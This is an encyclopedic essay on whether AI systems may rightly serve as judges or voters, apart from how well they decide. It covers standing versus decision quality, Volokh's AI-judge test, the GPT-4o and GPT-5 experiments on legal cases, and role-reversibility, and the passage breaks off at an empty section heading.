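# Whether AI may serve as a judge or a voter, apart from how well it decides

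## The right to decide and the ability to decide well

Judges and voters make decisions that bind other people. A judge settles a dispute or sentences a defendant, and voters choose a government for everyone, including those who voted the other way. As artificial intelligence (AI) has improved, lawyers and philosophers have begun to ask whether a machine could take on either role. Most objections concern performance, for example that AI makes mistakes, picks up bias from its training data, or reaches conclusions nobody can follow. Engineers might one day fix those faults. Another kind of objection would still apply, which is that judging and voting belong to a certain kind of being, or to someone who stands in a certain relation to the people affected.

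Two terms keep these objections apart. Decision quality is how correct, consistent, unbiased and well reasoned a decision-maker's decisions are. Standing is the status that entitles a being to hold a role, apart from how well it would perform it. (Lawyers also use "standing" for the right to bring a lawsuit, which is a different matter.)

### Two courts

Suppose a human judge presides over one court and an AI over another, and both hear the same 1,000 cases. Both reach the correct verdict in the same 940 cases, follow the same rules, and give equally good written reasons. A defendant who complains that the AI convicts innocent people has the same complaint against the human judge, who convicts the same people. A complaint about bias also applies equally to both, since no group fares worse in one court than in the other. Anyone who still objects only to the AI court is objecting to its right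 to decide.

When the human judge and the AI each decide 940 of 1,000 cases correctly, preferring the human judge adds no wrong verdicts. If the AI then corrects 30 of its 60 errors and leaves its other verdicts unchanged, it scores 970, and 30 people who lose wrongly before the human judge would win before the AI. Someone who still prefers the human court has to say whether standing is worth 30 wrong verdicts. They might answer that standing matters but can be outweighed, so that they would switch courts at some score between 940 and 1,000. Or they might treat standing as a condition that no gain in accuracy can outweigh, in which case they must keep the human judge even when the AI makes no errors. People who care only about results face a difficulty too, because they have no reason to prefer either court when both score 940, yet one more correct verdict from the AI would give them a reason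 to send it all 1,000 cases.

(The numbers are also tidier than life would be. An AI could reach 970 by fixing all 60 of the human judge's errors and making 30 new ones, and then 30 people would lose who would have won before the human.)

The equal-quality assumption, made for the sake of argument, is that the AI decides at least as well as the human it would replace. Nobody has shown this to be true of courts in general, and it would be hard to show. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judicial decisions, reports that experiments giving humans and algorithms the same task and information make the comparison unrealistic, while in studies of real courts it is hard to isolate a quantity that allows a valid comparison. The assumption is used to sort objections, and it can do that whether or not any machine meets it.

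### Results and other reasons

The two courts reflect an old division in political philosophy between instrumental and non-instrumental reasons for giving someone a role. Instrumental reasons concern the results, such as fewer wrongful convictions or better laws. Non-instrumental reasons concern what is good or fitting about that person holding the role, whatever the results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Democracy* sets out both kinds for voting. Pure instrumentalists, such as the philosopher Richard Arneson, argue that political power is power over other people, and that only protecting those people's interests or rights can justify it. They conclude that only the quality of the outcomes could justify one distribution of power over another. Their opponents appeal to liberty (each person should share control over the conditions of their own life), to public justification (laws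 need reasons that citizens can accept) or to equality (where people disagree, an equal say treats each as an equal).

This section concerns legitimacy, the property that gives a decision-maker the right to decide for others. Perceived legitimacy is people's belief that a decision-maker has this right. The worry that litigants would distrust an AI court, and so ignore its rulings, is an instrumental worry about the effects of low perceived legitimacy. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) argues that critics of automated decisions have largely invoked legitimacy without engaging the political philosophy that explains it.

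Danaher (2016), in *The Threat of Algocracy*, an article on government by algorithm, gives a reason to doubt both pure positions. If only outcomes counted, a court might justify treating witnesses cruelly whenever that made its verdicts more accurate. If only procedure counted, it might justify a process that led to plainly bad decisions, so long as everyone took part and was respected. Danaher favours a mixed view, but concedes that instrumentalists can count the witness's suffering as one more bad outcome. In the two courts, if people mind being judged by a machine, instrumentalists can count that too, but enough extra correct verdicts would outweigh it, as they would any other bad outcome.

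### The expert and the boss

One way to argue against rule by experts is to deny that there are experts in politics. Viehoff (2016), in *Authority and Expertise*, points out that this makes it hard to understand how people criticise politicians or choose between candidates. David Estlund (2007), in *Democratic Authority*, instead grants that some people know better but denies that this gives them the right to rule.

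Estlund argues that knowing what should be done does not by itself give a person the right to rule. He calls inferring one from the other the expert/boss fallacy: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He begins with the objection that government should be left to those who know, just as nobody would put a life-and-death treatment to a vote. He replies that a doctor's right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent, not from the doctor's knowledge, and most people have never consented to the government that rules them. Its authority, by which he means its moral power to require things of people, therefore needs some other basis, and knowledge alone is not enough.

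The inference lacks a premise. In *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006), a post in an online debate with the economist Bryan Caplan, Estlund considered the premise that whoever actually knows best may make and enforce laws. On that premise, we could determine whether Catholics have a right to rule just by finding out whether Catholicism is true. He adds that the argument is no better when applied to economists.

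In *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006), Caplan replied that "because I know best" sounds a good deal more satisfactory than "because there are more of us". He also thought Estlund's alternative came close to a circular defence of democracy. His reply has some force, because the fallacy shows only that a step is missing, not that nothing could supply it. Estlund agrees on this point, saying in *On Bosses* (2006) that his question is not rhetorical and that some bosses may have a good answer to it.

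His own answer is that authority needs a justification acceptable to every "qualified" point of view, which excludes the crazy and the vicious but includes many people who are simply mistaken. Deciding well is also necessary on his account, but it is not enough. If fairness were all that recommended elections, he says, a coin flip would do as well and cost less. His model is the jury trial. A jailer must not free a convict he privately believes is innocent, so even a mistaken verdict is binding, within limits. It is binding partly because trials tend to get things right. In the two courts, the human judge's 60 wrong verdicts can therefore have authority, but they would have none if the court decided at random.

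Estlund's argument less clearly rules out an AI. He objects to rule by experts because reasonable people may doubt who the experts are, or suspect that the educated share some hidden bias, and both are doubts about how well the experts would decide. His objection holds if reasonable people dispute that the AI reached 970 correct verdicts, but it loses much of its force if everyone accepts that record. The equal-quality assumption is therefore more useful when the equality is public knowledge as well as true.

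Epistocracy is rule by those who know most. In *AI rule and a fundamental objection to epistocracy*, Donahue (2025) imagines an AI more likely to decide correctly than any humans, singly or together, and argues that the most popular objections to epistocracy do not apply to rule by such an AI. He still objects that it would leave a people too little opportunity to build its own record of moral achievement. This is an unusual non-instrumental reason because it rests on what humans would lose by not deciding and would hold even if the AI had no defect.

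Instrumentalists need not accept that the best expert should rule. Lippert-Rasmussen (2012) observes in *Estlund on Epistocracy* that the available options may depend on who is choosing. An expert who picks the best of a poor set of options can do worse than a less expert chooser who has better options, so greater expertise does not guarantee better results.

### What the law already separates

The law already assigns roles partly on grounds other than ability. Nobody may judge their own cause, however fair they would be. In 1852 the House of Lords held that the Lord Chancellor, Lord Cottenham, could not sit in a case involving a canal company in which he owned shares, although nobody suggested that the shares had swayed him. A law professor in the public gallery may see the right answer before the judge does, but only the judge's verdict binds the parties. It binds them even if the professor's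 would have been better, unless a higher court overturns it.

The right to vote is also separate from the ability to vote well. A well-informed 15-year-old cannot vote in a national election, even though an ill-informed adult can. *Are There Demographic Objections to Democracy?* cites research in which voters often did not know who represented them or what the parties proposed. Estlund warns against reading too much into this, because parents also do badly on quizzes about raising children, and that hardly proves they raise them badly. In 1861, John Stuart Mill proposed tying votes more closely to ability by giving every rational adult at least one vote and the educated extra votes.

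Someone who thinks only results matter can explain each of these rules as a rough test of quality, applied to a whole class of people. Most 15-year-olds know less about politics than most adults, and an age limit costs less to run than an examination. A financial interest usually distorts judgement, and outsiders cannot see when it has not. A legal system in which any clever bystander could issue verdicts would never settle a dispute. The rules alone therefore do not show that the law already treats standing as important in itself.

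The assumption of equal quality weakens that explanation. A rough test is unnecessary when everyone knows that a particular candidate decides as well as the person who now holds the role. A single recognised verdict is still needed, but that only requires the judge to be appointed by someone with the power to do it, and it is no reason not to appoint an AI. Anyone who still objects to appointing one needs to explain what standing is.

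### What standing might be

The right to decide might depend on a capacity, so that only a being that understands reasons, and can give them to the person it rules on, may rule. It might instead depend on a relation between the one who decides and the one who lives with the decision. On this view they must be equals or share the same vulnerability, as in the demand for role-reversibility, which requires that judge and judged could each have been in the other's place. Finally, it might depend on a stake or membership, so that a say belongs to those whose interests a decision affects (the all-affected principle), to those whom a body's laws bind (the all-subjected principle), or to recognised members of the community.

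The capacity view is the one most closely tied to decision quality. If understanding matters only because it helps judges make fewer mistakes, it gives no reason to exclude an AI that is assumed to decide as well as a human. To keep the view separate from decision quality, its defenders have to hold that a litigant is owed a judge who understands, even when understanding would not change the verdict.

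Arguments from equality separate the right to decide from the ability to decide well more easily, because they do not rest on accuracy. Viehoff (2014), in *Democratic Equality and Political Authority*, tries to justify the idea that citizens should obey a democratic law because all had an equal say in it, and that disobedience fails to respect that equality. This reason to obey does not depend on whether the law is good. It applies more directly to voting than to judging, since no defendant has an equal say with the judge. Membership raises a difficulty even among humans. *Democracy*, in the Oxford Research Encyclopedia of Politics, treats as an open question whether people who are not recognised members of a political unit may, under certain conditions, be entitled to take part in its decisions.

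### Advising and holding the role

An AI can influence a decision without holding the role of decision-maker. *Towards a New Grammar of Reasoning for Artificial Legal Intelligence* (2026) examined judicial systems in several countries and found that some use AI as an assistant but none use it to replace human judges.

Danaher borrows a scale from the debate about military drones that also applies to courtrooms. With a human in the loop, the AI drafts a verdict that has no effect until a judge reviews or approves it. With a human on the loop, the AI's verdict takes effect unless a judge steps in. With the human out of the loop, nobody can step in. The AI is plainly an adviser only in the first arrangement, where a person's act gives the verdict its force.

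A person can hold the role of judge without making the decisions, as when a judge receives 1,000 machine-written drafts and signs them all unread. *Man and machine* discusses automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on automated advice, and Danaher adds that a person may be poorly placed to second-guess a system too complex to understand. Caputo (2026), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, argues that AI models are already acting like judges, since they interpret language and choose between courses of action. They do perform that activity, but this does not give their output the legal force of a judgment. An objection about standing may concern either the activity or the legal force. Someone who thinks a litigant is owed a judge who understands the case should object to the unread signature as much as to an AI judge, but the signature may satisfy someone who wants a fellow citizen to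 answer for the verdict.

### The case of opacity

Some objections that seem to be about whether an AI has the right to decide are actually about how well it decides. We can test an objection by imagining that the AI's fault is fixed, or no longer affects its decisions, and asking whether the same AI may then be a judge or a voter. If it may, the objection is not about what kind of being the AI is.

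Opacity, the difficulty of knowing how a system reached its output, is the most common example. Danaher treats it as a threat to legitimacy because people cannot take a real part in procedures they cannot understand. In *Beyond Transparency*, Pamuk lists what people fear from opaque government decisions: arbitrariness, unfairness, error, and abuses of power that the public cannot check. The first three are failures of decision quality that opacity hides. If the AI court gets the same 940 cases right, without bias and with reasons as good as the human judge's, those three concerns no longer apply.

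The public's inability to check power is harder to dismiss. Lazar, in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, argues that people must widely be able to know about governing power and to challenge it. An opaque system could fail that demand while making no mistakes, so the objection to opacity can go beyond the quality of decisions. It still isn't an objection to an AI's standing to decide, because a human official who gave no reasons would fail in the same way, and an AI that people could inspect and challenge would pass. Pamuk's remedy rests on the same assumption. She asks governments to justify a whole decision system by politically determined standards, in terms the public can follow, so that citizens can contest it and hold the people responsible to account.

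*The root of algocratic illegitimacy* (2025) argues against Danaher that opacity removes legitimacy only when it leads to some further breach of the public's rights or of a ruler's obligations, and that algorithmic decision-makers do not seem to be subject to those obligations in the relevant sense. Anyone who thinks rule by algorithm is illegitimate would then need another ground. Common-law juries are a useful check on intuitions about opacity, since they ordinarily give no reasons for their verdicts and few people conclude that jurors have no right to sit.

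## Volokh's thought experiment: an AI judge that writes better opinions

The equal-quality assumption gives no way to find out whether a particular AI decides as well as a human judge. Eugene Volokh, an American law professor, proposes a test in *Chief Justice Robots* (2019). He wrote the essay when AI legal analysis was, in his words, in its infancy, and he treated the question as a thought experiment in the tradition of the mathematician Alan Turing, who suggested in 1950 that a machine can reasonably be said to think if people cannot tell its conversation from a person's. Volokh supposes that a program passes Turing's test, then argues as well as a lawyer, and then writes opinions (the documents in which judges give their reasons) as well as a judge. At that point, he argues, we should in principle accept it as a judge.

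### From clerk to judge

Volokh starts by evaluating an AI by its output rather than its method. If a computer diagnoses illness reliably, doctors should use it, whether or not they call it intelligent. Likewise, he argues, a system that reliably writes sound opinions is good enough to judge. People may accept a human judge's one-line order because they trust her character or her oath, but an AI has neither, so people would need written reasons to accept its decisions.

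To pass Volokh's test, an AI has to do at least as well as the average human judge. He calls it the Modified John Henry Test, after the railway worker of American legend who raced a steam drill and won. John Henry was exceptional, but the railway only needed a drill that beat its average worker. An AI and perhaps ten human judges carry out the same ten or so tasks, and a panel of experts rates the results without knowing which are the AI's. The relevant average depends on the job, so an AI candidate for the Supreme Court would have to match the experienced appellate judges who usually compete for a seat there.

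The panel rates opinions by how persuasive they are. Volokh prefers persuasiveness to correctness because experts disagree about what is correct, and a single expert may find several answers defensible, but each can say whether an opinion convinced them. By persuasive, he means that the opinion convinces panellists its result is legally right, not just that they admire its craftsmanship. A panellist who is convinced can hardly claim that the author is bad at judging. The AI uses the same criterion to decide a case. It writes the best opinion it can for each possible outcome, estimates which one readers would find most persuasive, and adopts that one.

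Questions of fact need a different test, because the organisers can sometimes know the right answer. The contestants watch recorded testimony from cases where, for example, decisive evidence was found later. To pass, the AI has to find the truth as often as the human judges do.

The last step is to promote the AI to judge, after it has worked as a courtroom interpreter, written lawyers' briefs, and drafted opinions for a judge to edit. If judges almost never need to change its drafts, and it passes the test, Volokh would let it decide alone, much as a law firm makes an associate a partner once it no longer needs to check each piece of the associate's work. Keeping a human in charge can bring back the prejudices and friendships that the machine lacks. He suggests that businesses could try AI decisions in private arbitration first.

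Standing matters when the program is promoted to judge. A law firm associate is already the kind of being who can be a partner and only has to prove that the work is good. Opponents of AI judges deny that the same is true of an AI. Even so, Volokh does not commit Estlund's expert/boss fallacy, because he does not say that good opinions alone would give a program authority. He reads the US Constitution as providing for human judges and thinks that most AI judges would require a constitutional change with broad support. The program's authority would come from that change, and passing the test would give people a reason to make it.

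An opinion can also be persuasive but wrong. Volokh replies that retired judges on the panel would have decades of practice in resisting lawyers' tricks, and that nobody has a purely objective way of choosing human judges either. This is a fair reply if the AI argues about as well as the lawyers those judges are used to. It is weaker if the AI argues far better, because the AI could then pass the test by making a poor result look sound. But this worry is still about decision quality, as is Volokh's own main worry, hacking. One program might hear every case in a jurisdiction, so someone could gain far more by corrupting it than by bribing a single judge.

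### Rules, sincerity and compassion

Some objections concern what happens inside the judge. Volokh discusses one at length, from a 2014 paper by Ian Kerr and Carissima Mathen. Drawing on the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, they argue that following a rule means taking part in a way of life in which people learn rules, apply them and treat them as binding. On this view, a machine that never had a childhood might give the right answers without following any rule.

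Volokh answers with two imaginary machines. Judge Hal applies legal rules that its programmers gave it. Judge Robby generates millions of possible opinions and compares each with the binding precedents, which looks nothing like ordinary rule-following. If the panel finds that Robby's opinions fit the rules better than Hal's, Volokh sees no reason to prefer Hal. He makes a similar argument about the judge's oath, which he regards as a means to impartial decisions. Testers can check whether an AI decides impartially. For example, they can give it the same case twice with the defendant's race changed and tell it to forget the first version, which they can't reliably do with a human judge.

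Volokh claims only that an AI could give reasons that support its decision, since those might not be the reasons why the program reached it. He thinks people often do the same, reacting first and then looking for an explanation that will persuade others. An AI has no career to advance, so it will not rule to please voters and then hide that motive, though he grants that it cannot be sincere either.

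Volokh introduces compassion with a song that Yuliy Kim, a Russian songwriter, wrote in 1968 to honour lawyers who defended Soviet dissidents. The lawyer in the song cannot see how the judges, who are people like him, fail to understand other people. Volokh accepts that a machine may be incapable of compassion, but for him it is enough that its judgments are compassionate. The organisers of the test could ask the panel which decisions are the most compassionate, and the AI might win.

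This will not satisfy anyone who thinks a litigant is owed a compassionate judge. Volokh says his approach is a form of utilitarianism about choosing judges, because it asks which judges produce the results we want. Those results need not be utilitarian, he points out, since even a philosophy department full of Kantians could use whatever hiring process finds the best Kantians. His replies show that an AI might supply whatever rule-following and compassion contribute to the output, but they assume that the output is all that matters. He does allow that it might be reason enough to reject AI judges if the public refused to accept them, perhaps because people think dignity requires a human hearing. In the terms used earlier, this is an instrumental argument about perceived legitimacy.

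Richard Re and Alicia Solow-Niederman raise a different problem in *Developing Artificially Intelligent Justice* (2019). People's idea of a good result may change once machines produce the results. They contrast equitable justice, in which a judge may depart from a rule when applying it strictly would be unjust, with codified justice, in which a standard procedure treats like cases alike. They expect AI to favour codified justice and to shift the legal system's values towards it. Volokh cites their view that it remains an open question whether anyone can program a machine to make equitable exceptions, and replies that a machine that could not make them would fail his test. That is true if the panel still values such exceptions, but a panel whose members had spent 20 years under codified justice might not. The AI could then pass because the panel's standard had changed.

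### Judges and language models on the same cases

Language models have since made the premise much less remote. In *Judge AI* (2025), Eric Posner and Shivam Saran gave OpenAI's GPT-4o an appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment by Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn. The case came from an international war crimes tribunal, and the experiment varied whether the defendant was portrayed sympathetically or unsympathetically and whether the lower court's decision followed precedent. A judge who only applied the law would respond to the precedent and ignore the portrayal. GPT-4o did this, as a group of law students had. The federal judges were influenced by the portrayal, while the precedent had no detectable effect on them. Posner and Saran then tried and failed to prompt GPT-4o to decide more like the judges.

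Their follow-up, *Silicon Formalism* (2026), tested the newer GPT-5 on a car accident case that 61 federal judges had decided in another experiment. GPT-5 always reached the result that the experimenters counted as legally correct, and the judges reached it 52% of the time.

These results do not show that GPT-5 is the better judge. The human judges had about an hour and knew that nothing real depended on their answer. Some may have departed from the letter of the law because they thought the result unjust, which is a mistake under codified justice but may be a virtue under equitable justice. The experiments also did not include Volokh's blind panel. Still, the results make it hard to dismiss the equal-quality assumption as unrealistic, at least for narrow legal questions with the facts already on paper.

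These experiments cannot settle anything about standing, because they measure only what the judges and the models decided. Someone who thinks a defendant is owed a human judge can accept the 100% and 52% figures without changing their mind. The war crimes experiment did show, however, that the federal judges discussed precedent and policy in their written reasons without mentioning the personal details that had influenced them.

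### Predicting a judgment and making one

Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024) argues in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster* that an AI could match a good judge word for word and still be unfit to judge. He imagines two creatures, each in a universe that makes its predictions possible. The first, a Martian borrowed from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, knows every particle and physical force and can calculate what marks will appear on the paper when a judge prints her decision. The second, a "syntax monster," knows the statistical patterns in existing texts and can calculate which words the judge will write. Both predict perfectly, and people decide to let them do the judge's job.

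Suppose the ruling is that Tom must pay Chris ten shillings, and Tom asks why. The Martian can cite only particles and forces, and the monster only patterns of letters. Neither can give Tom a reason why he ought to pay. Ebrahimi Afrouzi calls a reason of that kind a normative rationale. It does not have to be a good one. A judge who says only that a rule requires payment has given one, even if the rule is pointless, and a tyrant's whim would also qualify. The judge only has to decide on the basis of something that could at least in principle justify the demand. If a judge could offer only a correlation, Ebrahimi Afrouzi says, Tom could reasonably dismiss the ruling and keep his money.

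The monster would do well in other jobs. It could replace an economist who forecasts markets, because forecasts rest on causes and correlations. It could also write tomorrow's book review in place of a critic, because it matters little why the review says what it says. But we expect a court to reach the right result for the right reasons.

Ebrahimi Afrouzi argues that every AI judge would be in the monster's position, because AI of the kind we have works from correlations. When an AI moderator flags a post as hate speech, it is predicting that human moderators would flag it. Better data only makes the prediction more accurate, and he thinks the same is true of generative AI. His argument does not assume that machines lack consciousness or cannot understand language. It does not depend on opacity either, since he would object just as much if we could read every correlation the machine used.

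Ebrahimi Afrouzi's reply to Volokh depends on the difference between a reason that supports a decision and the reason for which someone made it. An AI's opinion may contain excellent arguments, but if the program reached its verdict by another route, those arguments are no more the basis of the verdict than arguments a bystander thinks up afterwards. Volokh could answer that good arguments are enough, however the verdict was reached. Ebrahimi Afrouzi replies that in many cases nobody knows the right outcome beforehand, and several outcomes could be defended. The court's choice is then right partly because of how the court reached it, and a process that weighs reasons is easier to defend than one that tallies correlations. A human judge could fix the problem by deciding each case afresh, but then the AI would have nothing to do.

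This is his best argument because it applies where the comparison between the two courts fails. Nobody can say that an AI got 970 of 1,000 cases right if some of them had no right answer until a court gave one. He also denies that long court delays force us to accept AI judges, since governments choose how much to spend on courts.

### Models that reason in text

The description of AI as a predictor of human judgments fits an automated content moderator well, but it is less apt for a language model that writes out intermediate steps before it answers, as many now do. Such a model might write down a rule, note that Tom's contract meets its conditions, consider and reject an exception, and then reach a verdict, with each step affecting the next. "Because the rule requires it" might then be a true account of how the model came to rule against Tom.

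Ebrahimi Afrouzi can answer that the model produces each of those steps from correlations too. But he rejects the parallel argument about people, that human judgments come from neurons and so have no normative basis. He says that humans reason at the level of conscious thought, which most philosophers do not think reduces to neurons, whereas an algorithm does reduce to the activity of its circuits. A defender of AI judges can reply that the model also has a higher level, where the correlations produce an argument and the verdict depends on that argument. He would then have to explain why conscious thought can be the basis of a decision and a written argument cannot, without appealing to the machine's lack of consciousness, since he has said that his case does not rely on it.

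Experiments could partly settle whether the verdict depends on the written argument. Researchers could delete or reverse the rule in the model's written steps and see whether the verdict changes. If it did not, the written argument would have had no effect on the verdict, and Ebrahimi Afrouzi's objection would apply in full. Volokh himself accepts that an AI's explanation might not match the process that produced its decision.

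A changed verdict would count against the objection without refuting it, because the syntax monster's forecast would also change if the precedents did. But Posner and Saran's results weaken the comparison with the monster. GPT-4o did not decide as the federal judges did, even when prompted to, so it was not only forecasting what judges do. Perhaps it was forecasting how judges should decide according to legal texts. But a machine that reliably predicts what the law requires, by writing out the rule and applying it, is very close to one that works out what the law requires, and Ebrahimi Afrouzi does not say what would separate the two. His argument succeeds against a system that only forecasts human rulings, but he has not shown that it succeeds against a model that reasons in text.

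A critic could extend the objection to everything a trial judge does. A judge watches witnesses and decides whom to believe, drawing on a lifetime of dealing with people. She moves back and forth between the facts and the possible readings of a statute, and often finds her reasons in the course of deciding. On this view, a language model can produce text that resembles a judge's opinion, but it lacks the understanding behind each of these steps, and it works so differently from a person that more data will not supply it. The argument allows for a nonhuman judge, since anything with all the necessary abilities could be one, but it depends on a prediction about what machines will never be able to do. If a machine came to assess witnesses as accurately as judges do, the critic would have to explain what understanding adds besides accuracy.

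### Whether human judges do any better

Critics of AI judges often say that litigants are owed an explanation. According to Cox (2026), in *Hardwiring Hercules?*, these critics want to know what actually drove the decision and how it is justified, and they want the two to match. Cox calls this an aligned explanation and argues that even good human judges will not generally give one.

Cox's argument applies even to honest judges who know their own reasons, so it does not rely on the usual claims that the human mind is also a black box or that judges hide their biases. It starts from normative uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what one ought to do and can remain after every fact is known. A judge who responds to it rationally will consider both which view is most likely to be right and what is at stake if she is wrong. She might think, for example, that a statute probably allows a deportation,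 but that a wrongful deportation would be much worse than a wrongful refusal. If she refuses it and writes an opinion defending her reading of the statute, the opinion leaves out part of what moved her. Cox concludes that the demand for an aligned explanation gives no reason to prefer a human judge to a machine.

Ebrahimi Afrouzi can accept most of this, because he requires less of a judge. The judge in the deportation case considered what the statute might mean and how bad a mistake would be, and both could help justify a ruling. The federal judges in the war crimes experiment are a harder case for him, because legally irrelevant details influenced them. His general reply to such examples is that if human judges also lack a proper basis for their decisions, that condemns human courts without justifying AI ones. This is correct, but if both courts fail his standard, we can no longer use it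 to choose between them. He can still say that human judges often meet it and AI judges never could, but that depends on whether a model can decide on the basis of a rule.

Juries trouble him more, and he admits that they are a powerful objection, because a jury gives no reasons and its members may have had different reasons for their votes. He suggests that each juror may still have had a normative basis for the vote, or that juries decide only facts, which need no such basis. He is not sure either answer works, and accepts that he may have to limit his argument to trials without juries.

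Cox is equally doubtful about the case for automation. Its supporters often argue that people have no right to a human decision, only to a better one. This assumes that the people who build and approve the machine know what "better" means. Even if a self-driving car could predict exactly whom each manoeuvre would injure, its designers might not know which one it should choose. The common response is to pick a rule and build it in. Cox rejects this, partly because it ignores how much is at stake if the rule is wrong. Cox's title refers to Hercules, the ideal judge imagined by the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, and Cox thinks it would be dangerous to build such a judge without knowing what it should do.

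A car has no time to deliberate, so it may have to follow a general rule. But courts may exist partly to face hard questions one case at a time, and a program that answers such a question once may give the same answer in every later case. Cox does not claim to know in general how widely a single choice should apply, and notes that some engineers are already trying to build machines that are uncertain about their objectives.

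This affects the equal-quality assumption more than it affects standing. We can say that an AI decides at least as well as a judge only if someone can assess the decisions, and in the hardest cases nobody can do so with confidence. Volokh's panel can report only what persuaded it. The same difficulty would arise with human judges if a government made them all apply one rigid guideline.

### Is this about standing?

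Nothing in Ebrahimi Afrouzi's argument would bar an AI that really did decide for reasons from serving as a judge, though he regards such a machine as fiction, quite unlike AI as we know it. He does not require a judge to be human, and in a separate article he responds to the claim that a judge must be someone who could have stood trial.

Ebrahimi Afrouzi's objection therefore seems to be about quality, though no reader of the opinions could detect the difference. Decision quality includes how well reasoned a decision is, which can refer to the reasoning in the opinion or to how the judge reached the verdict. Volokh counts only the opinion, so the AI equals the human judge by assumption. Ebrahimi Afrouzi also counts how the judge reached the verdict, so two courts that issue identical opinions may still differ in quality.

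If a human judge secretly tossed a coin and then wrote a flawless opinion for the winning side, most people who found out would want a new hearing, even if they agreed with every word of the opinion. Their complaint would be about that decision. It would not show that she had never been eligible to be a judge, because she could have decided properly and chose not to. If Ebrahimi Afrouzi is right about AI, a machine cannot decide properly, so every decision it makes has the same fault as hers. The fault is then a reason to exclude AI judges as a class, which makes it an objection about standing.

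The capacity objection is thus about standing only if litigants are owed a decision made for reasons, even when deciding that way doesn't change the verdict. The coin toss suggests that many people think litigants are owed this. But a machine that could decide for reasons would satisfy them. Someone who wants to be judged by a fellow human being would still object to it.

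## The demand that a judge be someone who could stand trial

In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019) argue that a judge should be someone who could have been the defendant. This would give a defendant a reason to want a human judge even if a machine would reason and decide just as well, and the reason does not depend on what happens in the judge's mind.

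The two American law professors start with the common argument that people should stay involved in decisions because they catch errors that machines miss. They find this plausible today but expect it to weaken as the technology improves. They therefore imagine the courts of 2049, when machines judge better than people do, and look for a reason to keep human judges that would still hold.

### Trading places

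Proponents of this demand base it on role-reversibility. The judge must be subject to the same kind of judgment as the defendant, so that a person who sends a thief to prison could go to prison for theft, and the defendant must be someone who could have sat in judgment.

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson compare judgment by a fellow citizen with judgment by a king who applies the same rule. Suppose that either would convict a man of theft and give him a year in prison. The king is not bound by his own law, and the thief could never have been king. When a fellow citizen convicts the thief, a community is applying to one of its members a rule that binds them all, and any of them might have been the judge. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson call judgment on these terms self-rule. The king's verdict, however fair, is rule by someone else, and so is an AI judge's.

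Role-reversibility helps to extend the idea of an equal say from voting to judging. Under it, the judge and the defendant are unequal during the trial, but nothing about either of them determined in advance which one would judge the other.

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson also say that role-reversibility gives judging a sense of "there but for the grace of god". If that feeling only made verdicts more careful, its value would lie in decision quality, where the machines of 2049 already do better. For their argument to work, the feeling must matter as part of the relationship between two citizens, one of whom temporarily has power over the other.

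Brennan-Marquez and Henderson's central case is the criminal jury. A court calls jurors from the general population, and they hear a case and then go home to live under the law they have just applied. The defendant could have received the same summons. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson say this role-reversibility explains some of the jury's main features and is among the best reasons for keeping it, though they do not claim that anyone invented the jury for this purpose. A professional judge fits the idea less well, because a defendant who left school at 16 had little chance of becoming one.

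"Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment" concedes that being human does not matter in itself, since a king who cannot be put on trial is human and still fails the test. It accepts that an AI could be a judge or a juror once AIs can also be defendants, and that greater accuracy might outweigh the loss of role-reversibility. It also concedes that existing courts often fail the test.

A review of the article in Jotwell, an online journal in which legal scholars recommend new work, puts more weight on the "common humanity" of judge and litigants. It also says the rule of law requires anyone who dispenses justice to be eligible to be subject to the laws they apply. These are separate requirements, since a dictator who has placed himself above the law meets only the first and an AI that could stand trial would meet only the second. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson would reject the dictator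 but could accept the AI.

### A judge who could never commit the crime

In 1873 a federal court in New York tried Susan B. Anthony, a campaigner for women's suffrage, for voting in the previous year's election. The law denied her the vote because she was a woman, so none of the jurors, who were all men, could have broken it as she had. The trial seems wrong, and role-reversibility looks like a good explanation of why.

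A rule that a judge must be able to commit the very crime charged would exclude too many people. A judge without children could not try a parent for neglecting a child, and a judge who had never learned to drive could not hear a speeding case. It seems more sensible to require only that the judge be subject to criminal law in general. Both of those judges would then qualify, but an AI would not, because no criminal law applies to it.

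Anthony's jurors also meet the requirement that a judge be someone who could stand trial, since they could all have gone to prison for theft. But Anthony could not serve on a jury, so the explanation of what was wrong with her trial has to come from the other half of the definition, that the defendant could have sat in judgment. American federal courts still hold trials that do not meet this condition. It is a crime for a foreigner whom the United States has deported to return without permission. No citizen can commit this crime, and only citizens may serve on federal juries. Someone who finds these trials acceptable has to explain why being unable to change places matters less there, perhaps because the defendant is not a member of the political community. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson can instead say that such trials are defective, in line with their admission about existing courts.

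The second half of the definition also makes their concession about AI defendants less generous than it sounds. If AIs could stand trial, and judged so well that they held every seat on every court, the judges would be exposed to judgment, but no human defendant could have been the judge. To satisfy both halves, a legal system would have to leave some seats open to people, even if people were worse at the job.

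### What it would take to put an AI on trial

A legislature could make AIs liable to prosecution. Companies already are: they are legal persons, able to hold rights and duties, and American criminal courts can try and fine them. Yet nobody concludes that a company could sit on a jury. Legal liability alone is evidently not enough, and Brennan-Marquez and Henderson also want the judge to be vulnerable to the effects of judgment.

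It is unclear what would make an AI vulnerable to punishment. Its owner would pay any fine. Prison takes some of a person's limited years, while a program switched off for ten years may lose nothing. Deletion seems more serious, but a developer may be running thousands of copies of the model, and a court would have to decide whether it was punishing one copy or all of them. Retraining the model to follow the rule would protect the public, as repairing a car's faulty brakes does, but we would not ordinarily call either one punishment.

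Punishment seems to require a defendant with something to lose. If an AI cared about its own future or could suffer, deleting or confining it might be a punishment. But it would then probably also be a moral patient, a being whose interests count morally for its own sake. To qualify as a judge, a machine would therefore have to be one that we could wrong, and a government that wanted only accurate verdicts would have little reason to build one.

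A defender of AI judges might object that human vulnerability is uneven too. A fine that ruins one defendant is a minor annoyance to another, and a 75-year-old judge has fewer years to lose in prison than a 20-year-old defendant. Role-reversibility therefore cannot require the judge to face exactly what the defendant faces. But a human judge and a human defendant both have some money, liberty and time to lose, and as far as anyone knows, current AIs have none of these.

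### The ends that trading places might serve

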